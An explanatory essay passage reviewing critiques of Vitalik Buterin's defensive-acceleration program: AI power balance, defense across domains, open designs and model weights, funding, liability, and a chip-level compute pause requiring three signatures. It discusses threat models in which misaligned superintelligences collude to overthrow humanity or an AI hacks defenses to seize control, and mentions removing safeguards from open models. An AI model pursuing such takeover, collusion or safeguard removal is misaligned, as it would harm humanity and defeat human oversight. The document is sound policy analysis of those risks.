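If thousands of towns, companies and families run their own defenses, a would-be dictator has to defeat or win over each of them. Buterin warns that AI could otherwise let a five-person board control a country. He quotes a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away", and concedes that local bosses may steal and oppress under such conditions, though their victims can at least move.

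For this to work, no single AI can get too far ahead of the others. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Buterin explained that whether one does depends on how AI improves. Suppose one AI is 10% more capable than another. If both double in capability every year, the leader stays 10% ahead. But if smarter AIs are better at improving themselves, so that each one's percentage growth rate rises in proportion to its capability, the gap widens. By the time the weaker AI is ten times as capable as it was, the leader is 11 times as capable as the weaker one. The worst case is a sudden breakthrough that lets the first AI to find it make all the other breakthroughs before anyone can catch up.

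Buterin's experience with Ethereum also makes him doubt that a balance would last by itself. Thousands of independent computers run the network, and its community wants them to use several different programs so that one bug can't bring the whole network down. At one point more than 70% relied on a single program, Prysm, and the community had to make a deliberate effort to get this below 45%. Naam (2026) is more hopeful, arguing in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* that frontier AI has no natural monopolies. OpenAI's quick success in matching Mythos Preview at hacking supports Naam so far. However, a contest among a few giant companies is still much less decentralized than what Buterin wants.

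Even a lasting balance might not protect humans from the AIs. Lukas Finnveden, another coauthor of *AI-Enabled Coups*, argued in the same comments that several misaligned superintelligences could cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson thought one of them might make a deal with humans instead and expose the rest. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, answered that humans couldn't enforce such a deal or check that it was genuine. Having many defenders therefore protects much better against a tyrant or a fault in one company's AI than against a flaw that all the AIs share.

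### Protection that is hard to use for attack

Most of the defenses in Buterin's table would not alarm a neighboring country much. Air filters, for example, are no use for an invasion, and if a country publishes its designs, its rivals can protect themselves just as well. This is d/acc's clearest advantage over a lead in AI, which gives the leader offensive as well as defensive power.

Critics of "naive defensive acceleration" object that no technology is defensive in itself, as Countryland's wall illustrated. Buterin admits that his categories have unclear boundaries and that a technology may play different roles at different times, but he considers this a reason to apply the principle carefully rather than abandon it.

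The objection does apply to one of Buterin's favorites, technology for living without long supply chains, which he thinks has little use in attack. But fear of losing trade helps discourage governments from starting wars. A country that could make its own food, medicine and chips could invade a neighbor with much less fear of sanctions. The same technology would also help the neighbor survive a blockade, so the overall effect would depend on which of them got it first and which was more likely to attack.

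Kokotajlo argues more simply that passive protection isn't always practical. Police look for murderers, for example, because nobody can wear full body armor all the time. He agrees that passive protection is better where it works but would decide case by case. For superintelligence, he thinks the best strategy is to make sure the most powerful AIs are aligned, whether or not the others are.

### Whether every field has to hold

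Barnett and Scher, who proposed monitoring AI chips in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, object that defenders would have to succeed in every domain, because an attacker needs to find only one they neglected. Buterin has said that the overall result is what matters, so an attacker's advantage in one field isn't a failure by itself.

They partly assume different kinds of attack. Suppose the defenses in each of the four fields have an independent 90% chance of holding. If a single breach means catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 66%. If an attacker has to breach all four, its chance of success is only 1 in 10,000. A terrorist who wants to kill millions with a virus needs only one breach, while an AI that wants to take over the world and keep it probably needs several.

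But the fields aren't independent. Buterin writes that his biological defenses can protect whole populations only if local authorities control physical security, the AI can't hack everyone's defenses at once, and it can't persuade people to stop defending themselves. If the AI could hack those defenses, air testers might falsely report that the air was safe. Simple equipment with no network connection would keep working, which is a good reason to prefer it.

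Kokotajlo adds that defenses that help a country survive may not be enough for it to win. Even if France had a power grid that no AI could hack, it would still have to face an army of robots built by the American and Chinese economies. Buterin would answer that an attack is less likely if it would take a lot of resources and might fail. That might deter a cautious AI but not one that expected humans to shut it down soon anyway.

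### What attackers can copy

Open designs are available to everyone, including terrorists. A design for a better mask hardly helps them. But someone developing a new virus could test it against the same pocket air tester that everyone else carries, and keep changing the virus until the tester failed to detect it.

Decentralization also conflicts with one of the best biological defenses available today, the screening of DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Companies can screen orders only because customers have to buy DNA from them. Buterin points out that someone can already design a genetic sequence and receive it by post within five days. He wants people everywhere to be able to make vaccines locally, without global supply chains. If the equipment for that could also make any DNA its owner chose, there would be no supplier to refuse dangerous orders. The machines would need built-in screening,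 and their owners would have the time and privacy to remove it.

The conflict is sharpest for AI models themselves. Once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy the model and train away its safeguards. But Buterin argues that defense is hopeless mainly when one side gets far ahead, so keeping powerful AI in a few hands may create the weakness it is meant to prevent. Kokotajlo agrees with him that opposing all open models is becoming riskier. Still, Buterin doesn't think a company that advances the frontier of AI makes the world safer just by publishing the result.

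A scare over cryptography in December 2026 shows why others disagree. US agencies and eight large technology companies had just urged a rapid move to quantum-resistant encryption. Mowshowitz (2026) warned in *AI #197* that AI will keep producing such surprises, and that some might have terrifying consequences if closed American models didn't have a large lead. If an open model had made such a discovery first, criminals could have used it before anyone changed their encryption.

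It would make sense to publish defenses that are of little use to attackers, such as ventilation designs and verified software, and to hold back tools that find new weaknesses until people have had time to fix those weaknesses. But somebody would have to decide which tools to hold back, so Buterin's program would again need a central authority, though a smaller one.

### Too little time and too little money

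Buterin found the criticism about timelines the most compelling response to his first essay. The world can build all these defenses if superintelligence is 50 years away, but if human-level AI arrives in three years and superintelligence three years later, society also has to slow down the dangerous technologies.

Equipment takes years to install. A country that fitted good air filters in 5% of its buildings each year would cover 15% in three years and need 20 years to finish. It could start with hospitals, schools and trains, where filters would do the most good, but that would still fall far short of the world Buterin describes in 2042. Buterin argues that AI powerful enough to cover the fields with factories by 2030 could also put lamps and sensors in buildings by then. Davidson adds that an AI takeover would also require years of construction, so defenders who were six months behind might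 be fine. Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lag would probably be fatal, and expects that making an AI trustworthy would by itself set a company back by more than three months.

Defenders may also fail to build tools they could easily build. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, asked in the comments why nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of delusions that other AIs caused. One likely reason is a lack of paying customers. Everyone in a building benefits from clean air whether or not they paid for the filter, and a company that gives away its vaccine recipe can't easily charge for it. Buterin accepts that d/acc undermines many ordinary business models and has spent years looking for other ways to fund work that benefits everybody.

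One method Buterin helped develop, quadratic funding, adds up the square roots of all the donations to a project and squares the total. A project that gets $1 from each of 100 people receives $10,000, mostly from a matching fund, while a project that gets $100 from one person receives only $100. The formula rewards broad support, but Buterin concedes that it can become a popularity contest and neglect background work, like that of the volunteers who struggled with Glasswing's bug reports. In his newest scheme, deep funding, human jurors compare pairs of projects, and competing AI models extend their judgments to thousands of others. None of these methods yet raises money on the scale of an AI company's budget.

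### Making people pay for insecure machines

If timelines are short, Buterin is willing to support some regulation, but he distrusts rules that fit only today's technology. California's bill SB-1047, which he partly defended, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the governor vetoed the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a leading model for about $6 million.

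Buterin prefers liability, meaning that people whose AI causes harm can be sued. He would put much of it on users, both because they decide what an AI does and because they would then want tools they can control. Since many users couldn't pay for a disaster, he would also accept making the companies that develop or run the models liable. His most unusual idea is to make people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A company that left its servers poorly protected could then owe damages for what an AI did with them, which would give equipment owners a reason to improve their security.

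This would probably encourage useful precautions, but it could be harsh. A hospital might have to pay for a flaw that nobody had yet patched, like most of those that Glasswing reported. Insurers might also insist that every customer use the same approved security product, which would increase the risk of them all failing together. Liability can't deter an AI that doesn't care about lawsuits, or compensate anyone after a disaster that kills billions. Buterin acknowledges that it wouldn't restrain armies, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

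### A pause that needs three signatures

If liability rules weren't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. He thinks a year of emergency effort could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work. In his version, every industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that stops it from running unless it receives new signatures each week from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could keep one company's or army's chips running without keeping everyone else's running too. Laptops and phones would be exempt.

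This does bring back some central control. Any of the three bodies could stop nearly all large-scale AI by refusing to sign, and could threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute. But they couldn't use the system to spy on anyone or favor their friends. Buterin's pause would affect the government that asked for it as much as its rivals, whereas Washington chose who lost access when it cut foreigners off from Mythos 5. Buterin contrasts his plan with a proposal by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which the United States would win a decisive lead and then more or less force China to accept limits.

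Requiring all three signatures makes it hard to keep dangerous AI running in secret, because someone would have to corrupt or hack three separate bodies. It also makes accidental shutdowns more likely. If each body independently failed to sign in one week out of 1,000, the chips would stop by mistake in about 14% of years. If any two signatures were enough, that would happen in fewer than one year in 6,000. But two bodies could then overrule the third, which might be the only one without military ties. Letting chips run for an extra week or two after a missed signature would also prevent most accidental shutdowns, but it would delay a deliberate pause.

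The chips already in use don't have the secure component. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip had the lock, it would take more than three years for locked chips to provide 90% of that power, and nearly seven to provide 99%. Anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years would therefore have to start installing locks now. The system also needs inspectors, because a government that makes its own chips might leave the lock out.

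Buterin has since suggested applying a similar idea to the models themselves. EconoTimes describes a "transparent sandbox" that would physically split a model's weights across several countries, making it harder for any one organization to control the whole model. As with the signatures, nobody would have to trust a single owner, but several governments would have to agree on something important that they are probably competing over.

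He calls liability and the hardware pause stopgaps, because he expects laptops to match today's supercomputers in about five years. Both are meant to gain time for the other defenses. But a pause would also shut down most of the AI that defenders use, including national systems like Cyber Shield if they ran on locked chips. Air filters, repaired software and assistants on people's own devices would keep working.
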